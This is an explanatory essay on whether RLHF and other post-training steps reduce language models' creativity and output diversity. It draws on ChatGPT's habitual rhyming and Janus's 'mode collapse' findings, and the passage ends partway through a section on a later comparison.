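# Does reinforcement learning from human feedback make language models less creative?

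## The complaint about creativity and the explanations offered for it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Paid raters compare answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they will choose, and further training teaches the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. By 2023 RLHF had become the main method for turning a model that only predicts text into an assistant such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. Users and researchers complain that these assistants write dull prose and give much the same answer every time, and many of them blame RLHF. This is difficult to test because developers combine RLHF with other kinds of training that may be responsible instead, and because people who call a model uncreative do not all mean the same thing.

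In a May 2024 interview, *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said that all chatbots had a similar formal, dull way of speaking and that until recently they could write only rhyming poetry. Schulman had led the creation of ChatGPT and at the time headed OpenAI's work on post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Patel asked him whether the cause was who the raters were, the loss function (the quantity that training adjusts the model to minimise), or the way companies did RLHF at the time.

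Schulman did not choose among these explanations. He said there was a decent amount of room to vary how the training is done and that OpenAI was working to make the writing livelier, so he evidently thought at least part of the problem was fixable. He also suggested that raters might be carrying habits from one chatbot to another by pasting a labelling task into their favourite chatbot and copying the reply back, so that one company's model learns from another's. He thought people simply like some of the style, including bullet points, structure and often the "big info dumps". He said it was "not completely clear" how much came from quirks of the training and how much from what people actually want.

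Patel followed up about length, and Schulman gave another possible cause besides biases in the labelling. He said OpenAI tended to train on one message at a time rather than on a full conversation. If a rater sees only one message, a clarifying question or a short reply with an offer to say more looks less complete than a reply that covers every possibility.

These are an insider's impressions, and Schulman offered no measurements to support them. Earlier in the interview, he also recalled that OpenAI had released another model trained with reinforcement learning shortly before ChatGPT. He remembered it as good at writing and poetry but less accurate about facts and its own limits. If he remembered correctly, two models trained with reinforcement learning can write quite differently, which complicates the case against RLHF.

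### From base model to assistant

Nathan Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, uses the request "Write me a short poem about a goldfish" as an example, and it will serve to follow the training through. (Lambert prints the answer of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which rhymes although the request does not mention rhyme.)

The process starts with a base model, which has learned only to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in text taken largely from the web. It assigns a probability to every possible continuation. After the goldfish request, it might continue with a poem of any form or quality, or with a list of further poetry assignments, because web pages contain both. Schulman described post-training as deliberately aiming for a narrower range of behaviour. Some loss of variety is therefore intended, and losing the continuations that aren't poems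 is not a drawback.

Next comes supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect requests paired with example answers, and the model learns to imitate the answers. If most of the example poems rhyme, the model will learn to write rhyming poems for users, even if no rater has expressed a preference for rhyme. Lambert gives the number of examples used in two well-documented recipes. For InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose recipe became standard around the time of ChatGPT, OpenAI used roughly ten thousand examples, mostly written by people. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million, most of them written by other models, including GPT-4o.

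Human feedback comes after that. The model writes two goldfish poems and a rater picks the better one, perhaps on a five-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", with a tie in the middle. Developers commonly reduce this rating to a win or loss before using it. A win means only that the rater preferred that poem to the other, so one of two bad poems can still win. In a longer conversation, the rater normally judges just the final reply. The rater never judges the *set* of poems the model tends to write, so someone who reasonably prefers a rhymed poem to one in free verse has no way to record that the previous thousand also rhymed.

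Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which gives any answer a single score. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes an assumption commonly made at this step, that for each pair of answers there is a fixed probability that people prefer one to the other, and that disagreement between raters is noise around it. Suppose six raters in ten prefer the rhymed goldfish poem. The reward model then learns a somewhat higher score for rhyme, but it does not separately record that the other four preferred free verse.

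Reinforcement learning is the last stage. The model writes poems, the reward model scores them, and each update makes the higher-scoring kind more probable. Without a constraint, the model can drift into text that earns a high score without being good, so developers add a KL penalty, which subtracts from the reward an amount that grows with the model's distance from its starting point. A number called β sets the strength of the penalty. A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point, which leaves it less room to change in ways that raise the score.

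Much of this training now uses two other methods. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same sort of comparison but has no separate reward model. It trains the language model directly on pairs of answers, making the winning answer more probable relative to the losing one. RLHF and DPO are both forms of preference tuning. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the raters with a program that checks the answer, for instance by comparing a sum with the known result or by running a piece of code. In Lambert's second version of the goldfish request, each sentence must begin with the letter g. A program can check that but not whether the poem is any good, so RLVR by itself gives little direct guidance about style.

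People often use "RLHF" to mean post-training as a whole. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) reserves the term for methods that combine collecting feedback, fitting a reward model and optimizing the language model against it. The introduction to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* treats RLHF as one component of post-training, beside SFT and RLVR. The distinction has become more important as training has come to involve more steps. By 2026 several developers were training a set of specialist models, each with its own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and then training a final model on the specialists' outputs. Lambert counts nine specialists behind the Chinese model Kimi K3. Attributing such a model's prose style to "RLHF" does little to identify which step produced it.

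The loose usage has affected the evidence too. Mohammadi (2024), in *Creativity Has Left the Chat*, compared the base version of Meta's Llama 2 with the chat version and found that the chat model's output varied much less. When asked for a hundred imaginary customers, the base model produced ages from under 10 to nearly 70, while the chat model's customers were all between 28 and 35. Across 200 continuations of "Grace Hopper was", the average similarity between two texts, measured by the words they shared, was 0.16 for the base model and 0.35 for the chat model. Mohammadi attributes the narrowing to RLHF. But Meta had also trained the chat model with SFT, so comparing it with the base model cannot show which step caused the narrowing. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (February 2026) still described reduced diversity as a shift caused by "reinforcement-based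 alignment", citing Mohammadi's study as part of its support.

### Sameness and blandness

Patel's question combined two complaints. One is that many answers to the same request are alike, which researchers call low output diversity. The other is that a single answer, read on its own, is bland. Either problem can occur without the other, since a model could give everyone the same excellent goldfish poem or write a different mediocre one each time.

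Users can easily see this sameness by repeating a prompt in new chats. For TWiT's *Here's Why AI Sounds So Generic* (2026), the presenter Mikah Sargent opened five fresh chats with OpenAI's GPT-6 and asked each time for a short text cancelling dinner with a friend called Sam. Three replies shared the phrase "I need to cancel dinner tonight", and the other two were identical word for word. Sargent also asked five times for the capital of Australia and got the correct answer, Canberra, every time. Sameness is a fault only when many different answers would be acceptable, and researchers generally reserve the term mode collapse for cases where the model has many such answers available but gives only one or a few.

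One explanation for blandness is the company's priorities rather than the raters' taste. In January 2026 OpenAI's chief executive conceded that GPT-5.2 wrote worse than the older GPT-4.5 and attributed this to a decision to favour technical abilities, according to Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman admits GPT-5.2’s writing quality was “screwed up” by OpenAI* (2026).

Researchers measure sameness by drawing many answers to one request and comparing them. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) drew sixteen answers per prompt for *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* and scored each batch in several ways. The simplest score measures variety of wording, or lexical diversity. It is the number of distinct word sequences, one to five words long, divided by the number expected from a uniform random draw. For variety of meaning, or semantic diversity, another program converts each answer into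 an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The average distance between pairs of embeddings is near 0 if all the answers mean the same thing and near 1 if they are unrelated.

An average distance is hard to picture, so Karouzos and colleagues also report the Vendi score, which converts the similarities into an effective number of different answers. They divide the table of similarities between all pairs by the number of answers and compute its eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and so on, which add up to 1. The score is the exponential of their entropy, exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ). Sixteen identical poems score 1, and sixteen completely unrelated ones score 16. If eight are copies of one poem and eight are copies of an unrelated one, the eigenvalues are ½ and ½ and the score is 2. With a split of twelve and four, the score drops to about 1.75, because the rarer poem adds less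 to the variety a user would see.

The choice of measure can reverse the finding. On story prompts, one trained version of the open model Olmo 3 scored 0.80 for distinct word sequences, compared with 0.23 for its base model, but its embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The trained model told more similar stories in more varied wording, so measuring the wording alone would have suggested that training made it more diverse.

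These numbers don't measure whether any one story is good. Researchers usually rely on writers or editors to judge that, but experts are slow and expensive, so many researchers use another language model instead. This can go badly wrong, particularly for creativity. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tested whether open models would pick a story over the same words in random order. When asked which text was "better", every model passed. When asked which was "more creative", the base models passed but every model with post-training failed, and one of them chose the scrambled words 87% of the time. The models had 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and a stronger judge might do better. Still, a model judge needs to pass a check of this kind before its creativity scores are given much weight.

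The scrambled story also shows why diversity alone is not creativity. The story is novel and highly unpredictable but worthless. Nik Khah and Bahreini note that researchers usually define creativity as novelty together with value. They cite earlier work on temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word. Raising the temperature made stories only slightly more novel in readers' judgement and increased their incoherence more. Mohammadi, however, defines creativity as diversity of wording and meaning. Under that definition, a base model that drifts away from the subject of goldfish has an advantage over one that stays on topic.

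Training can raise a model's score for quality while lowering its separate score for diversity. The Olmo 3 stories that had become so alike were still judged better than the base model's stories in more than 97% of comparisons. This does not show that they were original or even interesting, because the judge was a language model and a base model that barely follows instructions is easy to beat. But it does mean that a fall in diversity cannot be treated as a fall in quality.

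### What each explanation predicts

Patel had suggested the raters and the loss function as possible causes, and Schulman added the tastes of users. The example answers used in the SFT stage of the pipeline are a fourth possibility. Each of the four should produce different evidence.

If raters are the cause, a different pool of raters, or different instructions to the same pool, should change the habit. A pool could certainly have its own tastes. Casper and colleagues report that about half of the raters in OpenAI's early work were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals, that about half were between 25 and 34, and that OpenAI had selected raters partly for agreement with its own researchers. Schulman told Patel that by 2024 the people rating English writing tended to be in the United States. He also suspected copying from chatbots, which would make a simple comparison of pools unreliable, because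 two otherwise different groups would teach the same habit if both pasted their answers from the same chatbot.

A rater's choice may also not reflect any real preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion on, or formed a preference on the spot from whatever was salient. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Judging harm is very different from judging poems, and they accept that raters probably have stable preferences where one answer is clearly better. The choice between two competent goldfish poems in different forms seems less clear. A rater with no preference still has to choose, and a visible feature such as rhyme or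 length could decide the choice. If so, the same rater should often choose differently on another day, or when the two poems swap places on the screen.

If the training objective itself narrows the output, the narrowing should appear even among equally good answers, where raters have expressed no preference for the model to learn. Mohammadi's argument against RLHF includes a worked example that comes close to testing this. A model chooses between two names for a chatbot, and four simplified updates raise the probability of the favoured name from 0.50 to 0.93. But that name had the higher reward from the start, so the example doesn't separate the effect of the scores from the effect of the optimization. It also leaves out the KL penalty, though Mohammadi acknowledges that real training includes safeguards. Isolating the objective would require giving both names the same score and checking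 whether the model still settles on one. Both explanations can also be true at once, if raters slightly favour some answers and the objective turns that slight preference into a near-certainty.

If the example answers cause the habit, it should be present after SFT and before any preference tuning. Nik Khah and Bahreini found something close to this. They measured how surprising each story was, token by token, to a base model from an unrelated family. For the Zephyr models, stories became about 25% less surprising at SFT, and DPO then changed almost nothing. For OLMo-2, the drop at SFT was 9%, and DPO reversed a little of it. However, when measured by each family's own fully trained model, the stories continued to become less surprising at the DPO stage. These figures measure the predictability of individual stories, so they do not directly show how similar the stories were to one another.

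The SFT explanation has another problem. When other chatbots write the example answers, as they did for most of Tülu 3's, a habit that appears at SFT may have begun with the raters who shaped those chatbots. The timing still identifies the step that passed the habit to the new model, which is useful to a developer who wants to remove it.

Finally, users may simply like the model's habits, in which case they should still choose them when shown real alternatives. Schulman was fairly confident that people like bullet points, but a single choice among whatever options were on the screen is weak evidence of that. Ghafouri and colleagues write that a genuine preference normally stays stable over time, survives a rewording of the question, predicts what people do, and fits with their related attitudes. Testing this for the goldfish poem would mean showing users a good rhymed version beside an equally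 good unrhymed one, asking again some weeks later, and watching which they keep. It would also mean having them read ten of the model's poems in a row, since a reader can enjoy the first rhymed poem and be tired of rhyme by the tenth.

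## ChatGPT's rhyming poems

The rhyming that Patel complained about dates from the end of November 2022. OpenAI released text-davinci-003 on 28 November and ChatGPT two days later. It had trained its previous model, text-davinci-002, with SFT, and it used RLHF for text-davinci-003. In *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?*, Scale, a company that supplied OpenAI with human feedback, asked both models for a short rhyming poem about winter in New York. The older model rhymed "descends" with "ends" and then mostly stopped rhyming. The newer one wrote eight lines in couplets, pairing "cold" with "bold" and "grace" with "lace". TechRadar's *GPT-3 is making even more art obsolete* reported that users were soon impressed by the newer model's poems and lyrics.

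Scale had asked for rhyme, so its example shows that the new model was able to rhyme but not that it did so habitually. There is evidence of the habit in a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Let's discuss our experiences transitioning from text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003*. One user there generated poems about eight friends and found that the new model's poems rhymed in most lines. The user had the impression that the older model's imperfect rhymes were more moving.

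Gwern Branwen, a writer who had been generating poetry with OpenAI's models since GPT-2, was at first excited by ChatGPT's fluency. After reading more of its poems, Branwen decided that ChatGPT could write only one kind, with four-line stanzas, end rhymes, very regular line lengths and a vaguely positive ending.

ChatGPT often rhymed even when asked not to. The Ann Arbor Observer reported that the poet Shutta Crum asked it for a non-rhyming poem in her own style and got one that rhymed "dance" with "glance" and "grace" with "chase". When she pointed this out, ChatGPT called the rhymes unintentional and offered a revision that kept "grace" and "chase". She then gave it one of her own poems as a pattern and added "DO NOT RHYME!", but the next poem rhymed "hands" with "strands".

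Jeffrey Ladish (2023) had the same trouble with GPT-4 in the week of its release. He got around it by asking for a list of words that don't rhyme and then for a poem whose lines end in those words. This worked with GPT-4 but not with GPT-3.5. Someone replied that asking for "free verse" also seemed to work.

### How often the models rhymed

Walt Whitman is a good test because he is famous for not rhyming. In *Bits of Grass*, Sawicki, Grześ and colleagues (2023) asked text-davinci-003, ChatGPT and GPT-4 for 300 poems each in Whitman's style, each from a short summary of what the poem should say. Most of the poems were in rhymed quatrains. They then gave GPT-4 seventeen of Whitman's poems as examples, as many as fit in its prompt, and only about 25% of the results departed from the rhymed, structured style. When they told ChatGPT and GPT-4 in conversation that the poems kept rhyming and shouldn't,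 most of the new poems still rhymed.

ChatGPT and GPT-4 had both learned some of Whitman's poetry. When Sawicki and colleagues asked for the text of ten of his poems by title, each model reproduced five almost perfectly.

Sawicki and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell the generated poems from real Whitman. It was right every time for the three models given only an instruction, and 99.5% of the time for GPT-4 with the seventeen examples. Poems from an older, smaller GPT-3 model fine-tuned on Whitman's poetry were much harder to tell apart from his, and the classifier was right only 61.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The classifier could have been using something other than rhyme, and no human readers checked its verdicts. The 25% figure is an impression from reading the poems, with no stated rule for what counted. The summaries described poems by William Ernest Henley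 and Christina Rossetti, so many of the subjects may have been unlike Whitman's. The researchers suspected that this made the imitations worse.

Walsh, Preus and Gronski (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Poetic Style?*, counted rhymes in a much larger set of poems. They generated about 5,700 poems with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, covering some 40 subjects and 24 forms, one of which was just "a poem". For comparison, they took about 3,700 poems from the websites of the Poetry Foundation and the Academy of American Poets. They used a pronouncing dictionary to identify the rhymes.

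| | Human poems | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems with at least one end rhyme | 65.0% | 90.2% | 89.5% |
| Average share of lines that rhyme | 29.5% | 63.9% | 65.2% |
| Share of stanzas with four lines | 16.7% | 66.8% | 59.6% |

The share of rhymed lines is the most informative of these measures, because a long poem can easily contain one rhyme by accident. The two collections are harder to compare because their mix of forms differs. Sonnets, which usually rhyme, make up 22% of the human sample and 4% of the models' poems, but the human sample also has a larger share of free verse and prose poems.

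Every sonnet and ballad the models wrote had at least one end rhyme, as expected. So did every aubade (a poem about dawn) and every pastoral, although neither form calls for rhyme. When Walsh and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a limerick about social commentary, it wrote five rhymed quatrains instead.

They chart the share of rhymed lines in free verse but give no figure in the text. In a sample they marked up by hand, about 74% of GPT-3.5's poems were mainly iambic (an unstressed syllable followed by a stressed one), compared with 53% of GPT-4's. They think GPT-4 may be better than GPT-3.5 at dropping this metre when asked for haiku, prose poems or free verse. This fits the reply to Ladish, since naming an unrhymed form seems to have worked better than asking for a poem and forbidding rhyme.

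ChatGPT sometimes rhymed even when asked to imitate unrhymed verse. In *ChatGPT*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2024) asked it for twenty lines about breakfast in the style of Milton's *Paradise Lost*, which is in blank verse, or unrhymed iambic pentameter. He got 28 rhymed lines. He explained the form and asked again, but all three attempts rhymed. So did three attempts at the unrhymed hexameter of Longfellow's *Evangeline*. These are single conversations, but Davis printed them in full, so readers can see what changed between attempts. ChatGPT changed the metre after his complaints, and its third Miltonic attempt was in roughly the right one, but it kept the rhyme and the quatrains.

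### Branwen's explanation

Branwen thinks the rhyming began with the raters' preferences. Some of OpenAI's customers had been writing poems with its models, so poems probably turned up among the answers that raters compared. Most raters are not poetry readers. Any literate English speaker can tell whether lines rhyme, but free verse is much harder to judge, and Branwen thinks most people dislike it. Raters would therefore tend to pick the rhymed poem, and the reward model would learn to score rhyme highly.

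A language model receives text as tokens rather than letters, so it has no direct access to spelling or sound. According to Branwen, both the chatbot and the reward model can recognise only the rhymes they have memorised. The chatbot therefore scores best by keeping to a simple form in which one of those rhymes will always fit, and the score does not penalise it for writing the same kind of poem every time.

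Branwen's claim about raters is conjecture, because he had no ratings of poems from OpenAI to show that raters favoured rhyme, or that they did so because it was easier to judge. The nearest evidence comes from other raters and other models. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) collected 720 comparisons of short poems from online workers, who judged originality, pleasantness and overall preference in separate tasks. People tended to prefer the poems that others found pleasant (an average rank correlation of 0.34), but preference had almost no relation to originality (−0.08). This fits the idea that paid raters reward easy poems. But West and Potts did not compare rhymed and unrhymed poems of equal quality, so their result can't show that people liked the rhyme.

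The claim that the preference for rhyme came from the reward model is also conjecture, though the timing supports it. The model trained on example answers rhymed poorly even on request, and the one trained with reinforcement learning rhymed all the time. According to The Decoder's *GPT-3.5*, the OpenAI researcher Jan Leike said that text-davinci-003 got higher preference ratings without being fundamentally more capable than its base model, and that aligning it had taken very little data and computing compared with pretraining. If so, the base model could probably already rhyme, and the later training brought that ability out. According to Branwen, Leike also said he knew of no special work on rhyme. However, OpenAI may have changed the training data between the two models, including the example answers, and new examples that happened to rhyme could have had the same effect.

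The claim about tokens has the most evidence. Branwen (2020), in *GPT 3*, found GPT-3 disappointing at rhymes, puns and anagrams but good at parody and satire. Two words that sound alike may have no token in common, so the model would have to learn separately that they rhyme. Putting spaces between letters, so that the model read them one at a time, considerably improved GPT-3's anagrams, and similar reformatting helped with acrostics and arithmetic. But when Branwen added phonetic spellings, the direct equivalent for rhyme, there was no comparable improvement.

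Branwen had predicted that no prompt would make GPT-3 rhyme fluently and that larger models would be only a little better. When ChatGPT did rhyme fluently, Branwen concluded that it had memorised more rhyming pairs than expected and was avoiding all other rhymes. ChatGPT's answers to questions about sound partly support this. It gave Branwen six different explanations of a simple pun, all wrong. It told Davis that "telephone" rhymes with "rotary" and "rhyme" with "know", yet it could write respectable verse of its own. Walsh and colleagues also found that the vocabulary of GPT-3.5's poems is narrow, with at least one of "embrace", "grace", "dance" and "dreams" appearing in 87% of them. However, a user who tried ChatGPT on unusual words found that it got many right. Branwen replied that finding a rhyme for a reasonably common word doesn't rule out memorisation.

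Research on newer models suggests that tokens hide less of a word's sound than Branwen thought. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, searched Alibaba's open Qwen-3 models for features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to something recognisable. They found separate features for sounds, such as the vowel and the final consonant in words ending in "-ayed". A feature for a vowel that many words share is more general than a list of memorised rhyming pairs. When they suppressed the features for one rhyme and boosted those for another, the larger models often switched to the new rhyme. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) also reports dedicated rhyme features in small models, and attributes them to the amount of web poetry and nursery rhyme in the training data.

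This knowledge is still patchy. The best rhyming accuracy Hanna and Ameisen measured was 0.6, for a model with 14 billion parameters. In tests on Greek verse, *LLMs Got Rhythm?* (2026) found that Anthropic's Claude 4.5 classified a perfect rhyme between two different words as repetition. These results don't show what the original ChatGPT had learned about sound, since outsiders can't inspect it.

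A more basic limit of the tokenisation argument is that it doesn't explain why ChatGPT rhymed at all. Most pairs of words don't rhyme, so a writer who couldn't hear sounds would produce mostly unrhymed verse, as the older text-davinci-002 roughly seems to have done. Tokens can explain why ChatGPT kept to familiar rhymes once something else had led it to rhyme.

Branwen also suspected that ChatGPT chose its rhymes in advance, because the line endings fitted too well to have been chosen at the last minute, and that tuned models did this more than base models. *What's the plan?* (2026) supports both suggestions for other models. Its measures of planning rise with model size and rise further with instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests.

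It is less clear where any such plan sits. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained simple classifiers to predict the second rhyming word of a couplet from a model's internal activity. They worked best on the last word of the first line and on the line break after it. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) intervened at the line break in open models and found no effect on the rhyme, but its method could detect a plan only through features that directly produce a rhyme word. Planning helps explain how a tuned model rhymes so well, but not why it rhymes when nobody has asked it to.

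### Other explanations

If ChatGPT rhymed simply because most poems on the web do, a base model should rhyme about as often, but in poems printed by West and Potts, a base model rhymed less often than its post-trained versions. They asked several versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, each with 70 billion parameters, for a four-line poem on an everyday topic, without specifying a form. Of the ten poems they print by the base model, on coffee and on sleep, five contain an end rhyme and only two rhyme throughout. All twenty poems they print on the same topics by two versions with full post-training contain end rhymes. The five sleep poems by Meta's own post-trained version all begin with the word "Softly".

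Thirty poems is a very small sample, and OpenAI's models may have behaved differently. Still, the base model tended to rhyme, and post-training seems to have made rhyming nearly certain. West and Potts print no poems from the version that had only supervised fine-tuning, so we can't tell from the examples whether the change came from that step or from the preference tuning that followed.

Popular taste could also explain the rhyming, and it is harder to separate from Branwen's theory. If most people like rhyme, raters who picked the rhymed poem accurately reflected what users want. Readers in a later experiment did rate ChatGPT's poems above those of famous poets. Under Branwen's theory, raters chose rhyme because they couldn't judge unrhymed poems. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers could check whether the preference for rhyme shrinks among raters who read poetry or have more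 time to decide.

However, a general liking for rhyme can explain only why ChatGPT rhymes by default, not why it still rhymed when Crum, Ladish and Davis explicitly said they didn't want it to.

Weak instruction-following might account for that. Models of the time often mishandled requests not to do something, and Davis found other instructions that ChatGPT couldn't carry out, such as writing lines of exactly four syllables. But it could follow some demanding ones. It wrote Davis a correct villanelle, a nineteen-line form with two repeating lines. Poor instruction-following should also produce other kinds of errors, including unrhymed poems when someone asked for rhyme. Text-davinci-002 made that mistake, whereas the complaints about ChatGPT nearly all concern unwanted rhyme. The most likely explanation seems to be that post-training tied the word "poem" very strongly to rhyme, and the models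 weren't good enough at following instructions to override that association. That would explain why "free verse" sometimes worked when "don't rhyme" failed.

### The early Claude comparison

If Branwen's theory is right, a model trained without the same raters should rhyme less. An early tester of Claude, which Anthropic began trying out in late 2022, reported that it didn't have ChatGPT's problem with poetry or prose, or had a much subtler version of it. Branwen took this as support. According to Scale's *chatgpt vs claude*, OpenAI had people rank the answers, while Anthropic used Constitutional AI, in which a model ranks them according to a written list of principles. The principles don't mention poetry, so on Branwen's view training with them didn't push Claude towards rhyme.

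The report is informal and gives no count of poems. Besides who ranked their answers, Claude and ChatGPT also differed in their base models, pretraining data and example answers, any of which could affect how they wrote poems. Branwen suggested that Anthropic also had less data from users, and so fewer rated poems. Scale's testers found Claude's writing more natural and its jokes better than ChatGPT's, which suggests a broad difference in style, but they didn't test poetry.

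Anthropic may not have removed human raters from the relevant part of the training either. In the version of Constitutional AI that it published in 2022, it used the principles in place of human judgements about harmlessness, but still used people's ratings to train the model to be helpful. A request for a poem about a goldfish has more to do with helpfulness. If Claude was trained that way, its raters could have favoured rhyme, just as OpenAI's might have. A fair test would be to train one copy of a base model on human rankings and another on a model's rankings, then count the rhymes in each copy's poems.

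A later page on Branwen's website, *Generative AI mode collapse*, makes the weaker claim that the next versions, Claude 2 and Claude 3, have a personality similar to ChatGPT's but write less unpleasantly. It also notes that other developers had been training on ChatGPT's output, which makes comparisons between companies even harder to interpret after 2022.

### Whether the habit has faded

Patel said in May 2024 that chatbots could write only rhyming poetry "until recently", which implies that the habit was already fading. But Davis had published his failed attempts at blank verse only the month before, and around the same time Walsh and colleagues found that GPT-4 rhymed as large a share of its lines as GPT-3.5. There seems to be no published count of how often models from 2025 or 2026 rhyme when asked for a poem in no particular form, so nobody can firmly date the change.

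Rhyming by default and rhyming after the user has asked for something else are separate habits, and either could have faded. The default had not entirely disappeared by early 2025, since GPT-4.5's goldfish poem, which Lambert prints, rhymes even though the prompt didn't ask for rhyme. One example can't show how common this was.

*Creating a digital poet* (2026) provides better evidence that a recent model can write unrhymed verse when someone wants it. Researchers spent seven months coaching a model through prompts to write poetry in Hebrew. It produced coherent free verse in the manner of several modern Hebrew poets, but they failed to teach it consistent rhyme and metre, the reverse of ChatGPT's problem. They suggest that a system trained to predict the next word lacks the planning that rhyme requires, which is hard to reconcile with the evidence of planning in English couplets. A weaker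 grasp of how Hebrew sounds seems at least as likely an explanation. If so, it supports the point that poor knowledge of sound leads to *unrhymed* verse unless something else pushes towards rhyme. The study is weak evidence about what models write by default, because a model after months of coaching is very different from one that has just received a one-line request.

If later models do rhyme less, then RLHF does not inevitably cause constant rhyming, since developers still use preference tuning. But this would not show that the raters caused the rhyming. Developers have changed the raters, the example answers and the size of the models, and have made models much better at following instructions. Any of these changes might have reduced the rhyming. Better instruction-following alone could stop a model from rhyming when a user asks it not to, even if it still rhymes by default.

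Rhyming in answer to "DO NOT RHYME!" is more clearly a training artefact than rhyming in answer to "Write me a short poem about a goldfish". Users who forbid rhyme plainly don't want it and lose nothing if the model stops rhyming, but many people who ask for a goldfish poem may have rhyme in mind.

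## A loss of variety blamed on RLHF in a model trained without it

Text-davinci-002, the model that rhymed poorly in Scale's test, also features in the best-known early report of lost variety. On 8 November 2022, about three weeks before OpenAI released the model's successor, the AI alignment startup Conjecture published *Mysteries of mode collapse*, by a researcher who uses the pseudonym Janus. The post helped to popularise the term "mode collapse" for language models, and its original title ended with "due to RLHF". Eleven days after publication, Janus announced that OpenAI had not used RLHF on the model.

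### What Janus found

Janus compared text-davinci-002 with davinci, the original GPT-3 base model, by looking at the probability each gave to every possible next token. When asked "Are bugs real?", davinci answered in many different ways. Text-davinci-002 kept replying that there is no one answer to this question, often with more than 99% probability on each token. Editing the reply partway through made little difference. When Janus inserted a remark that some people "naively believe mere shadows to be substance", the model worked it into the reply but still ended with the same sentence, that it is up to the individual to decide whether bugs are real.

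This example is less extreme than it looks. A reader who reran the question found a 36% chance that the reply would begin with "There", which usually led to the stock answer, and a 38% chance that it would begin with "Yes". Asking the model to be clear and concise raised the chance of a straightforward answer to over 95%.

The random-number results are harder to dismiss. Janus asked for a random integer between 0 and 100 and supplied the start of the reply, so that the next token would be the number. Davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with slightly more on 42, while text-davinci-002 put much more on 97. With other wordings, text-davinci-002's most likely number was usually 97, 33 or 42, with a probability of roughly 10% to 70%. An even spread would give each number about 1%. Astral Codex Ten's *Janus' GPT Wrangling* had earlier described another prompt for which the most likely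 number was 63, at 36%.

People are also bad at picking random numbers, so a biased answer might just be a good imitation of a person. To rule this out, Janus tried prompts in which the speaker only reports the roll of a fair die. Text-davinci-002 still favoured the highest number. It did produce a fairly even spread when the prompt looked like a Python session printing a random number, so it had not lost the ability to vary its answers altogether.

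Some people told Janus that the model was simply behaving as if it had a lower temperature. If so, raising the temperature should bring the variety back, but at 1.4 the answers about bugs hardly changed. At 1.9 they still followed the stock answer at first, then soon broke down into nonsense.

This can happen because of how temperature works. A temperature of T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose the stock token has a probability of 99%, one sensible alternative has 0.95%, and 50,000 nonsensical tokens share the remaining 0.05%. At a temperature of 1.9, the stock token falls to about 24%, but the sensible alternative rises only to 2%, while the nonsensical tokens together rise to 74%. The nonsensical tokens gain most of the probability that the stock token loses because there are so many of them.

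### The correction

Janus had spent months discussing the model's odd behaviour "due to RLHF" with dozens of people, and none had pointed out the mistake. OpenAI had contributed to the mistake by using the name InstructGPT in its publications for both the models in its RLHF paper and text-davinci-002. At the end of November, OpenAI published a fuller description of the training, which readers quoted under *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*. OpenAI had fine-tuned text-davinci-002 on answers written by people and on model-written answers that raters had scored 7 out of 7. This method, which OpenAI called FeedME, is a form of SFT.

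The post is therefore evidence that SFT can make a model repetitive. But it doesn't rule out the raters' preferences as a cause, because raters decided which model-written answers to keep, and repeated filtering can turn a mild preference into a strong habit without any reinforcement learning. Suppose an earlier model hedges in half of its answers, and raters give full marks to 40% of the hedged answers and 20% of the frank ones. Two-thirds of the answers they keep will be hedged, and a model that imitates them will hedge about two-thirds of the time. If developers then collect answers from the new model and filter them in the same way, the share rises to 80%, and a third round raises it to 89%.

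RLHF may also have had an indirect role. Jan Leike of OpenAI said that the highly rated answers came from a mix of previously trained models, with probably very few from base models. He didn't say how OpenAI had trained those earlier models. If RLHF had made some of them repetitive, text-davinci-002 could have become repetitive by imitating their answers.

This explanation fits the stock answers better than 97. Raters might well reward a cautious reply to a question that sounds controversial, but they have no obvious reason to prefer 97 to 58. The model's preference for 97 may be an accident of the training examples, since anyone who writes an example answer to "give me a random number" has to pick one number. Janus couldn't check this because nobody outside OpenAI had access to the training data.

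### The follow-up with text-davinci-003

OpenAI did use reinforcement learning on text-davinci-003, so it could be compared with text-davinci-002. In March 2023, researchers at Conjecture published *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, which compared both models with their base model, code-davinci-002. They measured the entropy of each model's next token, −Σ p ln p, on prompts that called for a random number. The entropy is 4.6 if a model gives all 101 numbers from 0 to 100 the same probability, and about 2.0 if it gives one number 70% and divides the rest evenly.

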